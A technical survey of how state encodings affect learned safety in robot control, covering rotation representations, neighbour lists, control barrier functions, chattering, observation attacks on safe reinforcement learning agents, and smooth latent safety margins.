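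Rotations in three dimensions are harder to encode. *On the Continuity of Rotation Representations in Neural Networks* (Zhou et al., 2018) shows that every encoding with four or fewer numbers is discontinuous, while five or six numbers are enough to avoid jumps. Euler angles, which describe a rotation as three successive turns, wrap around as a heading does. A quaternion describes a turn by θ about an axis u with four numbers, (cos(θ/2), sin(θ/2)·u). Reversing all four signs gives the same rotation, so designers often choose the version whose first number is positive. Turns of 179° and 181° about the same axis then have almost opposite quaternions, about 2 units apart, the maximum for unit quaternions. The nine entries of a rotation matrix have no such jump, and the matrices for these two turns are only about 0.05 apart. A common six-number encoding keeps two of the matrix's three columns.

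Jumps are a bigger problem in a network's output than in its input. A continuous network can't reproduce a jump in its output, so near the jump it must produce intermediate values, which may describe very different rotations. *Revisiting the Continuity of Rotation Representations in Neural Networks* (Xiang and Li, 2020) proves that for certain problems Euler angles and quaternions give completely wrong results for some inputs, whatever the network or training procedure. When the rotation is an input, the jump happens before the network, which only has to learn to respond the same way to two distant inputs. *Learning with 3D rotations, a hitchhiker's guide to SO(3)* (2024) therefore gives separate advice for inputs and outputs.

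### Do agents learn better without the jumps?

In *Learning and Optimization with 3D Orientations*, Ntagkas, Tsakonas and colleagues (2025) trained agents to turn a simulated object to a given orientation and to fly a quadrotor through a flip, changing only how the policy received orientation. Agents learned both tasks with every encoding, but those given rotation matrices or quaternions learned faster and varied much less between runs. After training from a single starting orientation, they also did better from random ones.

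An earlier and larger comparison gives less support to the idea that jumps are harmful. Schuck, Brüdigam and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with Lie Group Orientations for Robotics*, tested all 36 combinations of six encodings for the observed orientation and the action. They averaged 100 training runs for a freely rotating object and ten for a simulated robot arm. Quaternions with a positive first number did well despite their jump, and ordinary quaternions, which have no jump, did consistently worse. Schuck and colleagues suggest this may be because ordinary quaternions encode each orientation twice, with opposite signs, so the agent has to learn the same response twice. The choice of encoding also mattered less for observations than for actions.

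The two studies' results for ordinary quaternions differ, possibly because of their starting conditions. Schuck and colleagues drew starts and goals from all quaternions, so their agents encountered both signs of the same orientation. Ntagkas and colleagues always trained from the same start, so their agents may have encountered mostly one sign. Neither study included a safety constraint.

Experiments on action encodings also show that continuity alone doesn't determine which encoding works best. *SLA* (2026) compares four encodings of a robot's rotation commands on 50 simulated manipulation tasks. Rotation vectors, which give an axis and an angle in three numbers, averaged a success rate of 79.2%, compared with 74.3% for quaternions, 65.5% for Euler angles and 62.9% for the continuous six-number encoding. Rotation vectors jump at 180°, but these commands were changes from the current orientation,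 and such changes are usually much smaller than 180°.

Schuck, Samy and Schoellig (2025), in *A Primer on SO(3) Action Representations in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, also found that relative rotation vectors almost always produced the best policies, and noted that small relative rotations make discontinuities less of a problem. A jump has little effect if the agent rarely comes near it. For observations, a designer can sometimes choose coordinates that put the jump far from the headings where the constraint binds.

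### Lists of the nearest neighbours

A robot among other robots often receives a list of its nearest neighbours. Li and colleagues describe two such encodings for an aircraft. One lists the closest aircraft in order of distance, and the other lists the closest in each surrounding sector. Each entry includes the neighbour's distance, direction, heading and speed.

The sorted list jumps whenever two neighbours swap places. Suppose one aircraft is 400 m away on the left and another is 401 m away on the right. If the one on the right comes 2 m closer, the two swap entries. The direction in the first entry switches from left to right and the direction in the second from right to left, although the risk of collision has hardly changed.

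The sector list avoids this swap, but an aircraft that crosses a sector edge moves to a different entry. The list also keeps only the closest aircraft in each sector. Both encodings fill empty entries with zeros, so an empty entry has the same distance value as an aircraft at zero distance. When an aircraft comes within the 1,000 m sensing range, its distance entry can therefore jump from 0 to 1,000 before any rescaling.

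No sorting rule can remove every jump. *Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization* (2024) proves that there is no continuous way to put two or more points in a fixed order if they can move in two or more dimensions. Suppose two neighbours circle each other for half a turn, until each is where the other began. The set of positions is the same as at the start, so the list must be the same too. But if the list never jumped, its first entry would have followed the same neighbour throughout and would now contain the other neighbour's original position, so the list would have changed.

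Sorting can also increase the amount of training data an agent needs. *When and How to Canonize* (2026) studies encodings that choose one standard form for equivalent inputs, such as the same points in different orders. It proves that distance-preserving encodings are optimal for generalisation and that discontinuous ones can be poor. Sorting points by their first coordinate works badly when those coordinates are nearly equal, because tiny movements can rearrange the whole list. Similarly, sorting by distance can put six neighbours that are almost equally far from a robot in any of 720 orders.

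In *Decentralized Control of Quadrotor Swarms with End-to-end Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Batra, Huang and colleagues (2021) trained eight simulated drones, each of which observed six others, and compared ways of processing those neighbours. A network that received the neighbours as one long list failed to avoid collisions in most scenarios. Networks that ignored the neighbours' order did better, whether they averaged the encodings or used attention, which gives each neighbour a learned weight. Attention worked best for both reaching targets and avoiding collisions.

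Jumps may not explain this difference, because the order-free networks also processed every neighbour in the same way. They could apply what they learned about one neighbour to all six, whereas the ordinary network had to learn about each position in the list separately. Averaging also doesn't remove every jump, because when a new drone replaces one of the six, the average changes at once by a sixth of the difference between the two drones' encodings.

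Lists of neighbours can work in practice. In *Nearest-Neighbor-based Collision Avoidance for Quadrotors via Reinforcement Learning* (2021), information about the nearest neighbours was enough for a policy without memory to learn robust collision avoidance, given a sufficiently rich model of the drones' motion.

### Letting neighbours in gradually

A jump in the encoding can break a control barrier function's safety guarantee, because the controller can't limit how fast the function falls at the jump. If a new neighbour enters the list and the function drops instantly from 0.3 to −0.1, no action could have prevented the drop.

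Zhang, So and colleagues (2024), in *GCBF+*, avoid this with a graph control barrier function, which takes a varying set of neighbours and obstacle points as its input. They require that anything at or beyond the sensing radius R has no effect on the function's value or its slope. The list of neighbours may still jump, but they prove that the function changes smoothly over time. One form that satisfies the requirement is

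h = ξ₁(Σ w(xᵢ, xⱼ) · ξ₂(xᵢ, xⱼ))

where ξ₂ encodes each neighbour j from the viewpoint of robot i, w is the neighbour's weight, and ξ₁ turns the weighted sum into the barrier value. The sum doesn't depend on the neighbours' order. The weight and its slope must both be zero at R. For example, w could be (1 − d/R)² for a neighbour at distance d. With R = 0.5 m, a neighbour would have a weight of 0.0004 at 0.49 m and 0.25 at 0.25 m, so its influence would grow gradually as it approached.

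The proof also requires a list long enough that neighbours never replace each other at close range. Robots take up space, so only a limited number can be within distance R without colliding. Zhang and colleagues make the list long enough to hold that many, so its membership can change only at distance R unless there has already been a collision.

In the trained system, the weights come from attention. In tests they approached zero near R without explicit training to do so, but attention weights of this kind never reach exactly zero, so the network satisfies the conditions only approximately. The method also assumes that the sensing radius is large enough for the robots to avoid a collision. For two braking robots approaching head-on at 2 m/s, the radius must be at least 2 m.

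GCBF+ raised the success rate in crowded two-dimensional scenes from almost 20% with an earlier version to over 95%. It also changed the training loss and accounted for the robots' physical limits, so this result doesn't show how much continuity contributed to the improvement.

A proof of safety doesn't always require a continuous barrier function. *Discrete GCBF Proximal Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Safe Optimal Control* (2025) uses a condition that only compares the barrier's values at consecutive time steps. The function may jump when the neighbours change, as long as its next value is still high enough. Such a function is difficult to find, and the method again uses attention to make finding one more likely.

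### Chattering at the edge of a cell

A controller can get stuck at a jump if its actions on both sides push the system back towards the jump. The controller then switches rapidly between the two actions, which engineers call chattering. *Discontinuities and hysteresis in quantized average consensus* (Ceragioli, De Persis and Frasca, 2010) gives an example with three agents that try to agree on a number but receive only values rounded to the nearest multiple of Δ.

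The agents start at Δ, 1.5Δ and 2Δ, and the middle one adjusts its value towards the other two. If its value is slightly above 1.5Δ, it rounds to 2Δ, so the agent moves down at a rate of Δ. If the value is slightly below 1.5Δ, it rounds to Δ, and the agent moves up at the same rate. In continuous time, the equations have no ordinary solution from this starting point. In a real system, measurement errors or delays make the agent move back and forth across 1.5Δ, as *Quantization effects and convergence properties of rigid formation control systems* (2018) points out for robots that keep a formation.

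The same thing could happen at a cell edge to a robot that follows another. If the robot accelerates whenever its distance reading is in the farther cell and brakes whenever the reading is in the nearer one, it keeps returning to the edge between them. If that edge lies on the safety boundary, the robot stays where a small delay or sensor error is most likely to cause a violation.

A common remedy is hysteresis, which uses different thresholds for switching on and off. For example, a proximity flag might come on below 1.2 m and go off only above 1.4 m. *Stability of quantized time-delay nonlinear systems* (2008) explains that the system then needs time to cross the gap before it can switch again. If the distance changes by at most 0.5 m/s, the flag can't switch more than once every 0.4 seconds. Hysteresis causes some unnecessary caution, because the flag may still be on at 1.3 m. Another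 remedy is a dead zone, in which the controller ignores small errors, but this makes the final position less accurate.

Quaternions can cause chattering too. Mayhew, Sanfelice and Teel, in *On the Non-Robustness of Memoryless Path-Lifting Schemes for Quaternion-Based Attitude Control*, studied a controller that turns an object back to a target orientation and receives the quaternion with a positive first number. When the object passes a half turn from the target, the quaternion changes sign and the controller reverses its torque. They proved that arbitrarily small measurement errors can hold the object near a half turn from its target by always making it appear to be on the side where the torque opposes its motion.

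In their simulation, the errors were at most 10°. The object rotated past the half turn several times, but after 50 seconds it had lost so much energy that it became stuck. The torque then alternated so quickly that its average was zero. These errors were designed to disrupt the controller, but random ones can also cause chattering. In a simulation in *A Novel Four-DOF Lagrangian Approach to Attitude Tracking for Rigid Spacecraft* (2022), random errors in the quaternion made a controller without hysteresis chatter for the first nine seconds. With a hysteresis gap of 0.4, the sensitivity to these errors disappeared.

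Hysteresis works because it gives the controller a memory of which side it was on. In *Robust Global Asymptotic Attitude Stabilization of a Rigid Body*, Mayhew, Sanfelice and Teel report that no quaternion controller without such a memory can both reach the target from every orientation and withstand measurement noise. These controllers were all designed by hand. A learned policy with the same input could develop the same weakness, but Schuck and colleagues saw no loss of performance from the quaternion jump in simulations without adversarial errors.

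### Agents close to the limit

Small errors in the observation can cause many violations even where the encoding doesn't jump. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, attribute this partly to how safe agents maximise reward. They prove that when some unsafe policy would earn more reward than the best safe one, the best safe policy uses its entire cost budget.

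For example, suppose a cautious policy has a cost of 10 and a reward of 100, a riskier one has a cost of 50 and a reward of 200, and the budget is 25. An agent that follows the riskier policy in 37.5% of episodes has an average cost of exactly 25 and an average reward of 137.5. Any agent with budget to spare could increase its reward this way. The budget is different from the edge of the recoverable set, but the two are often related. If a robot gets more reward for running faster but incurs a cost when it exceeds a speed limit, its best speed is just below the limit, where slightly underestimating its speed can lead to a violation.

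Liu and colleagues designed two attacks that slightly change the agent's observations without changing the real state. The maximum-cost attack uses a cost critic to find the observation that will make the agent choose the most costly actions. The maximum-reward attack looks for the observation that will lead to the most reward. This also makes the agent unsafe, because any policy that gets more reward than the best safe one must exceed the budget. The maximum-reward attack can be hard to notice because the reward doesn't fall.

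The experiments tested the attacks on simulated cars, drones and four-legged robots. In the Run tasks, agents had to move fast without crossing side boundaries or exceeding a speed limit. In the Circle tasks, they earned reward for following a circle that extended outside the safe area. The attacks could change each input by at most 0.05 for the car and 0.025 for the others. The table gives the average cost per episode for ordinary safe agents and for agents trained under the maximum-cost attack. The last column shows how much less reward the attack-trained agents earned without an attack.

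| Task | Ordinary, no attack | Ordinary, cost attack | Ordinary, reward attack | Attack-trained, cost attack | Attack-trained, reward attack | Reward lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, Run | 0.2 | 184.0 | 184.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10% |
| Drone, Run | 0.0 | 79.0 | 78.8 | 3.0 | 13.5 | 24% |
| Ant, Run | 1.3 | 65.6 | 120.7 | 2.2 | 5.3 | 12% |
| Car, Circle | 1.3 | 38.6 | 89.2 | 1.4 | 9.0 | 40% |
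| Drone, Circle | 4.6 | 24.1 | 20.0 | 0.9 | 11.2 | 56% |
| Ant, Circle | 4.5 | 67.4 | 80.6 | 1.9 | 9.0 | 35% |

Training under attack greatly reduced the violations, but it also reduced the agents' reward by 10% to 56%. Training with random errors did not protect the agents as well. In the car's Run task, an agent trained that way still had a cost of about 184 under either attack. The reward attack was easier to notice in some tasks than in others. It raised the car's reward in the Run task from 561 to 625, but cut the drone's reward in the Circle task from 707 to 122.

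Another defence, state-adversarial regularisation, penalises a policy for responding differently to the original and perturbed observations. It reduced the cost to between 12 and 14 in the car's Run task, but in the car's Circle task the cost under the maximum-cost attack was 126, higher than without the defence. The more recent *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) reports different results for an attack that needs no access to the controller's internals. Regularisation reduced the cost under this attack, while adversarial training gave inconsistent protection. The best defence may therefore depend on the attack.

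### Why a jump makes small errors worse

Liu and colleagues didn't vary the encoding, but their theory suggests how a jump would affect the result. If an attacker changes the observation at a single step, the expected total cost rises by at most

2Lε(pC + γC/(1 − γ))

where L is the policy's Lipschitz constant, ε is the largest change to the observation, C is the highest cost per step, p is the highest probability of entering an unsafe state at the next step, and γ is the discount factor.

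Suppose L and C are 1, p is 0.1 and γ is 0.99. If the robot receives its heading as a sine and cosine, an error of 0.02 radians changes the observation by about 0.02, so the cost rises by at most about 4. If the robot receives the raw angle, the same error at the wrap changes the observation by 6.26, and the bound becomes about 1,240. This bound is uninformative because the total discounted cost cannot exceed 100. The policy may still be safe if it has learned the same response on both sides of the wrap.

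Attacks that make only small changes to the encoded observation can miss this weakness. An attacker who can change the raw angle by at most 0.05 can't move it from one end of its range to the other, but an ordinary sensor error of 0.02 radians can. An attack can include such errors only if it perturbs the heading before it is encoded.

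## What does a smooth encoding guarantee?

A smooth encoding guarantees that a small change in the state causes only a small change in the observation. If the cost critic is smooth too, its estimate of danger rises gradually as the robot approaches the safety boundary. Smoothness does not guarantee that the estimate is correct, or even that safe and unsafe states have different encodings.

### How much distance a critic needs

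Suppose the encoder has Lipschitz constant L and the cost critic has Lipschitz constant K. If the robot moves a distance r, the encoding changes by at most Lr, so the critic's estimate changes by at most KLr. *Vacant Holes for Unsupervised Detection of the Outliers in Compact Latent Representation* (2023) uses the same rule, that the constants of chained functions multiply, to limit the slope of a whole network by limiting each layer. For the estimate to rise from 0 to 1, the robot must therefore move at least

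r ≥ 1/(KL)

With K = 5 and a sensor that scales a 3 m range to one unit, L is 1/3 per metre and r is at least 0.6 m.

For the braking robot at 2 m/s, the lowest achievable cost jumps from 1 to 0 at the safety boundary, 1 m from the wall. The critic can't reproduce that jump and must be wrong somewhere in a band 0.6 m wide. If its estimate is 0.5 at 1 m and changes linearly, it reaches 0 at 1.3 m and 1 at 0.7 m. An agent that accepts estimates up to 0.1 then places the boundary at 1.24 m, which is cautious. With few crashes in the training data, the whole band could instead lie between 0.4 and 1 m, and the same agent would place the boundary at 0.94 m, too close to the wall to stop in time.

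Scaling a 30 m range to one unit widens the band to 6 m, which is consistent with the poor results of robots trained on distances divided by 30 m. However, K describes an already trained critic. More training can make it steeper, so the bound doesn't limit what an agent could eventually learn.

A critic that learns the margin instead of the cost avoids the problem. At 2 m/s, the lowest future margin is d − 1. It rises by 1 per metre, or 3 per unit of the encoding, so a critic with K = 5 can represent it exactly.

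### Why the slope also needs a lower limit

An encoder that returns 0 for every state has a Lipschitz constant of 0. It is perfectly smooth and useless, because the critic's estimate can never change. Research on how networks recognise unfamiliar inputs therefore often uses a two-sided condition, called bi-Lipschitz:

l‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖E(x) − E(x′)‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖

where l is greater than 0. As *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022) explains, the lower limit prevents feature collapse, in which a network gives distinct inputs the same internal representation.

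According to *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022), reducing L alone can make collapse worse because it draws all the representations closer together. The paper compares two small networks that classified a toy dataset equally well, so test accuracy could not reveal that one had nearly collapsed the two classes in its internal representation.

The lower limit asks for more than safety needs. The encoder that Lutkus and colleagues used for two cars discarded the cars' absolute positions, so it had l = 0, yet it kept everything that mattered for the distance between them. If h is the lowest future margin, it would be enough to have some constant C for which

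|h(x) − h(x′)| ≤ C‖E(x) − E(x′)‖

States with the same encoding then have the same margin, so the fiber defect is zero, and a function of the encoding with slope C can reproduce the margin exactly. An upper limit on the encoder's slope does not guarantee any of this. For example, in the two-coordinate system of Mootz and colleagues, the encoder that keeps x and drops y has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but no certificate exists.

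*Bi-Lipschitz Autoencoder With Injectivity Guarantee* (2026) relaxes the lower limit differently, by applying it only to inputs at least a chosen distance apart. This makes training easier but could be risky near a safety boundary. With a threshold of 0.5 m, the encoder could merge 0.8 m and 1.2 m, which lie on opposite sides of the boundary at 2 m/s.

### Turning a perception error into a margin

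Lipschitz constants are most useful when they convert a known error into a safety margin. *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Dean, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) does this for robots that estimate their state from complex measurements such as camera images.

Under an action u, a barrier function h changes at a rate A(x) + B(x)u, where A is the part that happens without control and B describes the effect of the action. An ordinary control barrier function requires

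A(x) + B(x)u ≥ −αh(x)

The robot can't check this condition because it has only an estimate x̂ of the state. If the estimate is always within ε of the true state, the measurement-robust version is

A(x̂) + B(x̂)u − ε(L_A + αL_h + L_B‖u‖) ≥ −αh(x̂)

where L_A, L_h and L_B are the Lipschitz constants of A, h and B. Moving from the estimate to the true state can change A by at most εL_A, αh by at most εαL_h, and the effect of the action by at most εL_B‖u‖. The subtracted term covers all of these changes, so the ordinary condition holds at the true state. Strong actions need a larger margin because the robot is less sure of their effect.

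For a slow robot whose controller sets its speed u directly, h can be the distance d to a wall. Then A is 0 and B is −1 everywhere, so the condition reduces to u ≤ α(d̂ − ε), where d̂ is the measured distance. With α = 1 per second, an error bound ε of 0.4 m and a reading d̂ of 1.4 m, the robot may approach at 1.0 m/s instead of 1.4 m/s. It stops when the reading falls to 0.4 m.

Sometimes no action can satisfy the condition once the margin is subtracted. When the braking robot is exactly on its safety boundary, full braking holds d − v²/4 at zero, which only just satisfies the ordinary condition, so any margin makes the condition impossible to satisfy. Dean and colleagues' theory avoids this by allowing actions of any strength. A robot with limited brakes needs a more cautious barrier that keeps some braking in reserve.

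Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, addressed limited actions by restricting the safe set to states from which a known backup controller would keep the system safe. They tested the method on a real Segway, which had to stay within 2 m of its starting point while a user drove it forward at 1 m/s. Its camera-based position estimate had an error bound of 0.4 m. With the ordinary filter, the estimated position stayed inside the limit but the true position crossed it after 6.7 seconds. With the robust filter, both stayed inside. The method still assumes that some action always satisfies the robust condition, and they left proving this for general systems to future work.

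### What the guarantee assumes about perception

Dean and colleagues assume that each measurement determines the state uniquely, so every fiber contains a single state and the only error comes from the robot's imperfectly learned conversion from measurements to states. An encoder that hides speed violates this assumption. Better sensing can reduce estimation error, but as Mootz and colleagues point out, it does not shrink a fiber, because the encoder determines which states share a fiber.

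The error bound must also hold at every state the robot may visit, whereas machine learning usually measures average error. To connect the two, Dean and colleagues use a model in which the error at a state is at most

Mr + σ/√n

where n is the number of training examples within a distance r of that state, and M and σ depend on the learning method. With M = 1, r = 0.05 and σ = 0.5, an error of 0.15 requires 25 nearby examples and an error of 0.1 requires 100. The designer needs this density throughout the safe set, and more examples where the barrier tolerates less error.

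In Dean and colleagues' simulation, a model trained on 800 examples estimated a Segway's position and tilt from images. The Segway left the safe set with the ordinary filter but stayed inside it with the robust one. Even in this controlled test, the largest error in the robust run was 0.201, slightly above the assumed bound of 0.2. They also estimated the Lipschitz constants from slopes between neighbouring grid points, which can miss a steeper slope in between.

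Measurement-robust barriers assume a fixed bound on perception error. *ATOM-CBF* (2025) describes this as a weakness because the bound is harder to justify when a camera captures something unlike the training data.

Large estimation errors cause difficulties even when the bound on them is correct. *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (Rober, Jia and How, 2026) explains that a valid measurement-robust barrier may not exist even if an ordinary one does, and that finding one becomes harder as the error grows. Filters that instead look for one action that is safe for every possible state can become too cautious when the robot can't tell which way to steer around an obstacle, as with the narrow post that may be on the left or the right.

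Rober and colleagues propose a compromise. Their filter assumes the worst case for how the system moves by itself, but uses the estimated state to determine the effect of steering. It can then steer to one side of the obstacle. But safety is no longer automatic, because the real effect of steering may differ from the estimated one. The filter can check afterwards whether its chosen action had enough margin to cover that difference.

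### Why classifier margins saturate

Robots that work from camera images rarely have a formula for the margin. People can label an image as safe or failed far more easily than they can say how close it is to failure. Latent safety filters therefore usually learn the margin as a classifier, and *When World Models Lie* (2026) still describes this as the standard design. The filter then learns the lowest future margin as a value function V:

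V(s) = min{ℓ(s), max V(f(s, a))}

where ℓ is the margin, f(s, a) is the next state, and the maximum is over actions a.

Nakamura and colleagues show why a classifier's output is a poor measure of safety margin. Training pushes the output above 0.75 for safe states and below −0.75 for failed ones, but does not teach the classifier to distinguish safe states close to failure from those far from it. The output is also limited to between −1 and 1, so it saturates near 1 until failure and then drops almost at once.

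Suppose a filter on the braking robot requires each 0.1-second step to preserve at least 90% of the value. At 1.5 m and 2 m/s, a margin equal to the distance gives a value of 0.5. Coasting would reduce it to 0.3, so the filter makes the robot brake at about 1.5 m/s² or more. With an ideal classifier, the value is 1 at every recoverable state and −1 at every other state. Coasting preserves the full value until one more step would cross the boundary, so the filter does nothing until then. It then has to make the robot brake almost as hard as it can, instead of intervening gradually as intended.

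### How steep can the value function be?

To show that a smoother margin helps, Nakamura and colleagues derive a limit on the steepness of the value function. They use the discounted version that reinforcement learning normally solves:

V(s) = (1 − γ)ℓ(s) + γ min{ℓ(s), max V(f(s, a))}

Consider two states a small distance apart. If the current margin determines the minimum, their values differ by at most L_ℓ times that distance, where L_ℓ is the margin's Lipschitz constant. If the future determines it, the same action moves the two states at most L_f times as far apart, where L_f is the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics. The value function's constant L_V then satisfies L_V ≤ (1 − γ)L_ℓ + γL_f L_V. Rearranging and combining the two cases gives

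L_V ≤ L_ℓ · max{1, (1 − γ)/(1 − γL_f)}

The rearrangement works only if γL_f is below 1, which means that discounting must outweigh the rate at which nearby states separate.

This condition is demanding. With γ = 0.995, the discount factor in the experiments, the bound behaves as follows:

| L_f | γL_f | Largest possible L_V |
|---|---|---|
| 1.000 | 0.9950 | 1.0 × L_ℓ |
| 1.002 | 0.9970 | 1.7 × L_ℓ |
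| 1.004 | 0.9990 | 4.9 × L_ℓ |
| 1.005 | 0.99998 | 200 × L_ℓ |
| 1.051 | 1.046 | No bound |

The last row describes the simulated car that Nakamura and colleagues used. It moves at one unit per second and chooses an action every 0.1 seconds. Two cars at the same position with slightly different headings move apart, so a small difference between two states can grow by about 5% per step in ordinary distance. The theorem therefore does not cover this car. The braking robot has the same constant, because a difference in speed becomes a difference in position.

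The value function can still be smooth when the condition isn't met. For the braking robot, the undiscounted value d − v²/4 has a Lipschitz constant of only about 1.4 at speeds up to 2 m/s. Nakamura and colleagues present the theorem as motivation, and note that its assumptions may fail in a learned latent space or give weak bounds when a robot makes contact with objects.

### Training a gentler margin

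Their method, LatentCBF, keeps the safe and failed labels but trains the margin on them differently. It raises the margin's output for safe latents and lowers it for failed ones. It also picks random points on straight lines between safe and failed latents, and penalises the margin if its slope there differs from a small target. This gradient penalty encourages a steady transition. A further term keeps the output positive for safe latents and negative for failed ones, so that zero still marks the edge of the failure set.

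The penalty limits how steeply the margin changes with latent distance, but only on average at the sampled points. It does not constrain the encoder, so if similar camera images map to distant latents, the margin can still jump. To check the combined effect, Nakamura and colleagues measured the largest change in the margin over a single time step as the car drove. The penalty reduced it by 86%, from 1.2 to 0.17. Overall classification accuracy was similar, but the share of states wrongly classified as safe rose from 0.63% to 1.0%, while the share wrongly classified as failed fell from 2.5% to 0.6%.

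LatentCBF also trains its value function on data from both a cautious safety policy and the robot's normal policy. Earlier filters learned mainly from the safety policy, and their training data included few of the actions that the normal policy would propose.

The simulated car had to pass two round obstacles. In the hardware test, a robot arm followed a policy learned from both safe and unsafe demonstrations, and had to lift an open bag of sweets without spilling any. The table compares filters that switch fully to the safety policy with barrier filters that choose the nearest acceptable action. The third column gives the average size of the corrections to the car's turning rate.

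| Filter | Margin | Car: correction | Car: no collision | Arm: spilled | Arm: stalled | Arm: safe lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | 41% | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switching | Classifier | 1.5 | 97% | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Switching | Smooth | 2.0 | 100% | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Barrier | Classifier | 1.3 | 97% | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Barrier | Smooth | 1.1 | 100% | 0% | 20% | 80% |

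Nakamura and colleagues report 45% smoother interventions, based on the fall from 2.0 to 1.1 between the two filters with a smooth margin. The improvement over the older design, a switching filter with a classifier, is smaller, at about 27% (from 1.5 to 1.1). The corrections also varied widely, with standard deviations of around 1.

On the arm, LatentCBF raised the rate of safe lifts from 38% to 80% across three starting positions, with 20 trials at each. It succeeded in every trial at the position where the unfiltered policy always spilled. All the filters succeeded in every trial at the position where the policy was already safe. At the third position, where the policy's behaviour varied, LatentCBF succeeded in 40% of trials, partly because its corrections sometimes led the policy into situations unlike the policy's training data.

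### Are smooth margins necessary?

The theorem puts an upper limit on the value function's slope, so a smooth margin is sufficient for a smooth value function when the condition on the dynamics holds. But a steep margin does not always produce a steep value function. Suppose the margin drops abruptly from 5 to 3, but every route from either side of the drop passes through a place where the margin is 1. The undiscounted value is then 1 on both sides.

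If the margin takes only the values 1 and −1, so does the undiscounted value, which must therefore jump at the safety boundary, where recoverable states meet unrecoverable ones. Discounting barely reduces the jump. A state n steps from an unavoidable failure has a value of 1 − 2γⁿ, which is about −0.9 for n = 10 and γ = 0.995, while every recoverable state has a value of 1. A filter meant to intervene gradually therefore needs a margin with intermediate values.

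Still, safety does not require smooth margins. In the hardware tests, the barrier filter spilled nothing with either a classifier margin or a smooth one. It stalled in 62% of trials with the classifier margin and 20% with the smooth one, so smoothness helped the robot finish its task. In the simulation, the classifier-based filters avoided collisions in 97% of runs, compared with 100% for the others. The training data affected safety more clearly. When Nakamura and colleagues kept the gradient penalty but trained the value function without data from a task-oriented policy, the arm spilled in 20% of trials in a separate lifting test.

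A gentler filter still needs an informative margin. *Perception-Limited Smooth Safety Filtering* (Smaili and Berkane, 2025) describes a filter that multiplies its correction by a weight, which grows smoothly from 0 at the edge of the sensing range to 1 at the boundary of the safe set. The paper proves that the system stays in the safe set if the barrier function is differentiable and the controller can always influence it. If the margin were saturated, the weight would stay at 0 until the system had almost reached the boundary.

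### Barriers and classifiers in latent planning

*Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Aware Latent-Space Motion Planning* (Ravula and Ramesh, November 2026) initially appears to show a larger safety benefit. It compares two ways of planning movements for a simulated robot arm in a seven-dimensional latent space. The older method adds a classifier's estimated collision probability to the planning objective. The paper's method plans each step without regard to obstacles, then uses a learned barrier function to correct any step that loses too much of the safety margin.

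With one fixed obstacle, the barrier planner reached the target without a collision in 75.6% of 500 scenarios, compared with 63.6% for the best of 35 classifier configurations. Its paths were collision-free in 82.0% of scenarios, compared with 68.2% for the classifier. The barrier was considerably better than the classifier, but almost one in five of its paths still hit something, so it was far from a guarantee. When the obstacle could be in any of four positions, a barrier that received the position as an input succeeded in 83.8% of scenarios.

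With random obstacles, the barrier's success rate fell to 33.0%. The team's reproduction of the original classifier method achieved 70.5% in matching scenarios, although with different planner settings. Ravula and Ramesh trace the barrier's failure partly to its training data, which came from a planner that ignored obstacles. In use, the planner often reached states where the barrier's value was already in the unsafe range. At a value of −0.28, a rule that limits how much of the margin a step may lose requires almost no improvement.

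These results are weak evidence about smoothness, because the barrier also differed from the classifier in its training data and in how it corrected the plan, and Ravula and Ramesh did not measure the slope of either function. They also trained the barrier to be at least 1 for safe states and at most −1 for unsafe ones. This closely resembles the loss that Nakamura and colleagues blame for saturated classifiers, and it makes the function steep where safe and unsafe states are close together. A rule that compares successive steps adds some gradation, but they used no gradient penalty. The 12-point advantage may come mainly from separating the correction from the search for the target.

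### Smooth according to which distance?

A Lipschitz constant depends on the metric used to measure distance between states. Le Lan, Bellemare and Castro (2021), in *Metrics and continuity in reinforcement learning*, illustrate this with two extreme metrics. If every pair of different states is a distance of 1 apart, every bounded function is Lipschitz, but the agent can't use experience in one state to learn about any other. If all states are at distance 0, only constant functions are continuous, and the agent treats every state alike.

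Changing only the units can change whether the theorem applies. In the simulated car of Nakamura and colleagues, suppose we count a heading difference of one radian as 20 units of distance instead of 1. The dynamics constant falls from 1.051 to about 1.0025, so γL_f drops below 1 and the theorem applies. If the margin depends only on position, the value function can be at most about twice as steep as the margin in the new distance. In the original units, this allows a slope of up to 40 times the margin's constant per radian of heading, so the guarantee we gained by changing units is loose.

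*On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) points out that two-sided slope limits rely on a fixed distance measure, which can be difficult to choose for high-dimensional data such as images. Moving a robot half a centimetre may change thousands of pixels in a photograph, while a small puddle on the floor changes only a few.

Bisimulation metrics avoid comparing appearances. They measure how differently two states behave, using the rewards and next states that follow each action:

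d(s, t) = max over a of [ |r(s, a) − r(t, a)| + γW(s, t, a) ]

Here r is the reward and W is the Wasserstein distance between the next states, the smallest average distance we would have to move the possible next states of s to turn them into those of t. We measure that distance with d itself, so d is defined in terms of its own values at later steps. If each action has only one possible outcome, W is the distance d between the two next states.

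Le Lan and colleagues prove that the best achievable total reward after any action differs between two states by at most d. The immediate rewards differ by no more than the first term, and the future rewards by no more than the second. An encoder that merges states at distance 0 therefore loses nothing an agent needs to maximise reward. This guarantee does not extend to every policy an agent might follow during training, so they propose another metric, based on the largest difference in value under any policy, which is much harder to compute.

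Bisimulation can also be too strict, because it separates states whenever some sequence of actions could reveal a difference. In tests on 100 random problems with 200 states each, simpler metrics based on differences in value generalised better.

### Does a metric built on reward preserve cost?

A bisimulation metric built on reward alone does not generally preserve cost. Suppose two corridors with the same layout lead to a robot's charger, and one crosses an area reserved for people. Entering the area adds 1 to the cost but doesn't affect the robot's motion or reward. The same actions produce the same rewards in both corridors, so matching positions are at distance 0. An encoder trained to reproduce this metric can merge these positions, and no critic using its output could then learn which corridor violates the constraint.

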